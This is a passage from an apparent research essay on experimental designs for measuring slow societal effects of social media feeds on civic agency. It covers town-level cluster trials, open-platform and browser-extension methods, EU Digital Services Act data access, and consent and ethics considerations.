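To detect society-wide effects, researchers have to assign whole towns, rather than individuals, to different feeds. Suppose only one resident, Ana, starts seeing notices of council meetings in her feed. She goes to a meeting, and the council gains one listener. If everyone in town sees the notices, 40 people may turn up and the council may behave differently, which would also affect residents who never open the app.

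This takes many towns. People in the same town tend to answer alike, partly because they share a council, so each additional person adds less information. The required number of people rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*

where *m* is the number surveyed per town and *ICC* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between towns. With 200 people per town and an *ICC* of 0.01, the factor is about 3. Detecting 0.065 SD would then take about 11,100 people in 56 towns on each side. Even with an unlimited number of people per town, the trial would need about 37 towns on each side. A society-wide effect might be larger than an individual one, in which case fewer would do.

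Researchers could also vary how many people in each town get the alternative feed. If 80% of users in some towns switch, the other 20% keep their ordinary feed but live among people with a different one. Comparing that 20% with people in towns where nobody switched would show how much of the effect spreads from person to person or through local institutions. Town trials can also measure residents' actual influence, for example by counting how often the council replies to them or changes a plan after a hearing.

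Only a platform could change the feeds of whole towns, and residents would still follow accounts from elsewhere. Public bodies could more easily run such a trial with a civic chatbot. If an election office introduced the chatbot to one county at a time, in random order, it would deliberately create the kind of delay that arose by chance in the television and broadband studies. Like those studies, the trial would miss harm done through national politics.

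### Running a trial without the platform's help

Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, compare seven kinds of social media experiment. Trials run by platforms are realistic and can be very large, but they need the company's approval. Independent researchers can use browser extensions, which reach only people who install them and may stop working when the platform changes its software.

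Browser extensions also miss most phone use. If an extension changed only a quarter of what people saw, and the effect shrank in proportion, the one-year effect would be 0.016 SD and the trial would need about 59,000 people per group, 16 times as many.

Researchers could also use an open platform such as Bluesky, a social network similar to X where anyone can build a feed and let other users subscribe to it. They could offer two feeds that differ by one rule and randomly assign volunteers to them. Users can change apps without losing their accounts or contacts, which might help keep a long trial going.

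Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate this approach high on realism but low on keeping the groups separate and on technical ease. They assigned the ratings themselves, and they did not rate how well each approach supports long studies because they treat duration as a choice for each study. But duration matters a great deal when the effect is slow. A platform can leave a setting unchanged for a year, while an independent team has to maintain its software, and its participants can switch to another feed at any time. Volunteers who join Bluesky for the trial may also keep getting most of their news elsewhere.

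A simpler trial is possible in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to use that feed for a year, without writing any ranking software. If only half of them complied, the average effect would halve and the trial would need four times as many people. Switching feeds might also change how much time people spend on the platform, as it did in earlier trials of chronological feeds.

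### Access to platform data in the EU

The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms to study "systemic risks", which include harm to civic discourse and elections. According to Peers, the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the services under these rules in August 2026. A study of slow effects from feeds or from ChatGPT therefore seems to fit the purpose. The European Commission (2025) explains that applicants must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge.

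Researchers have been able to apply through this route only since October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 they had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained data. Regulators had still approved no requests by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk. *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that requested TikTok data on the first possible day and waited nearly four months to learn that its application had failed on five of seven points, including proof of its independence from commercial interests.

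Public posts are easier to get. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission found in its decision against X that platforms may not refuse access to public data solely because a researcher isn't affiliated with an institution. But public posts don't show what any particular user saw.

Even with full access to platform data, researchers could not control anyone's feed. The most useful data might come from the platforms' own experiments, which researchers have asked for. If a company had kept random groups on different feeds for a year, its records could show which group read more local news or joined more community groups. Researchers would still have to survey users from each group to learn how capable or listened to they felt. Individual voting records are harder to obtain in much of Europe than in the United States.

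### Consent and possible harm

Researchers can detect a slow harm only after some participants have suffered it. A trial that allows this is easiest to justify when it removes a suspected cause instead of adding one. Nearly everyone already uses the ordinary feed, so people who stay on it are no worse off than they would have been without the trial. Removing a feature can also do harm. Instagram's recommendations modestly raised turnout in the trial by Derksen and Guess, so taking them away might lead some people not to vote. Random assignment is defensible as long as nobody knows which group is better off. That argument would not justify assigning people to a feed designed to convey that voting is pointless.

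Medical trials often have an independent board that checks results along the way and can stop the trial. A board could do the same here, but it would mostly catch sudden harm. In the example with *r* = 0.98 and 3,700 people per group, a survey after three months would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting the effect. Checking more often also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the feed had no effect, four checks at the usual 5% threshold would produce a false alarm about 13% of the time, so the board would need a stricter threshold, which would make early detection even harder.

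Asking for consent is right in principle, but few people may agree to take part, as happened in the 2020 ad trial, and those who do may be unusually interested in politics. Platforms usually avoid this problem by not telling users about their experiments. Facebook assigned people to its no-ads group without asking them. No ethics board reviewed the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, although people could choose whether to answer its survey.

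Telling participants that a feed may be making them feel powerless could itself discourage them, as alarming articles about disinformation made readers less satisfied with democracy. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that their feed will change and what data the researchers will collect, ask for consent again every few months, and explain the full purpose at the end. In a town trial, researchers cannot get consent from everyone the change might affect, but they could seek approval from the elected council, announce the trial publicly, and let residents opt out of the changed feed.

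Some precautions would defeat the purpose of this research. Condom-Tibau and colleagues give an example of a trial on Bluesky that hides participants' new posts from everyone outside the study, since those people never agreed to take part. That may be sensible for a trial of misinformation labels, as in their example. In a study of civic agency, a participant who posted about a council meeting would reach almost none of the neighbors who might have come, so the trial would remove the influence it was meant to measure.
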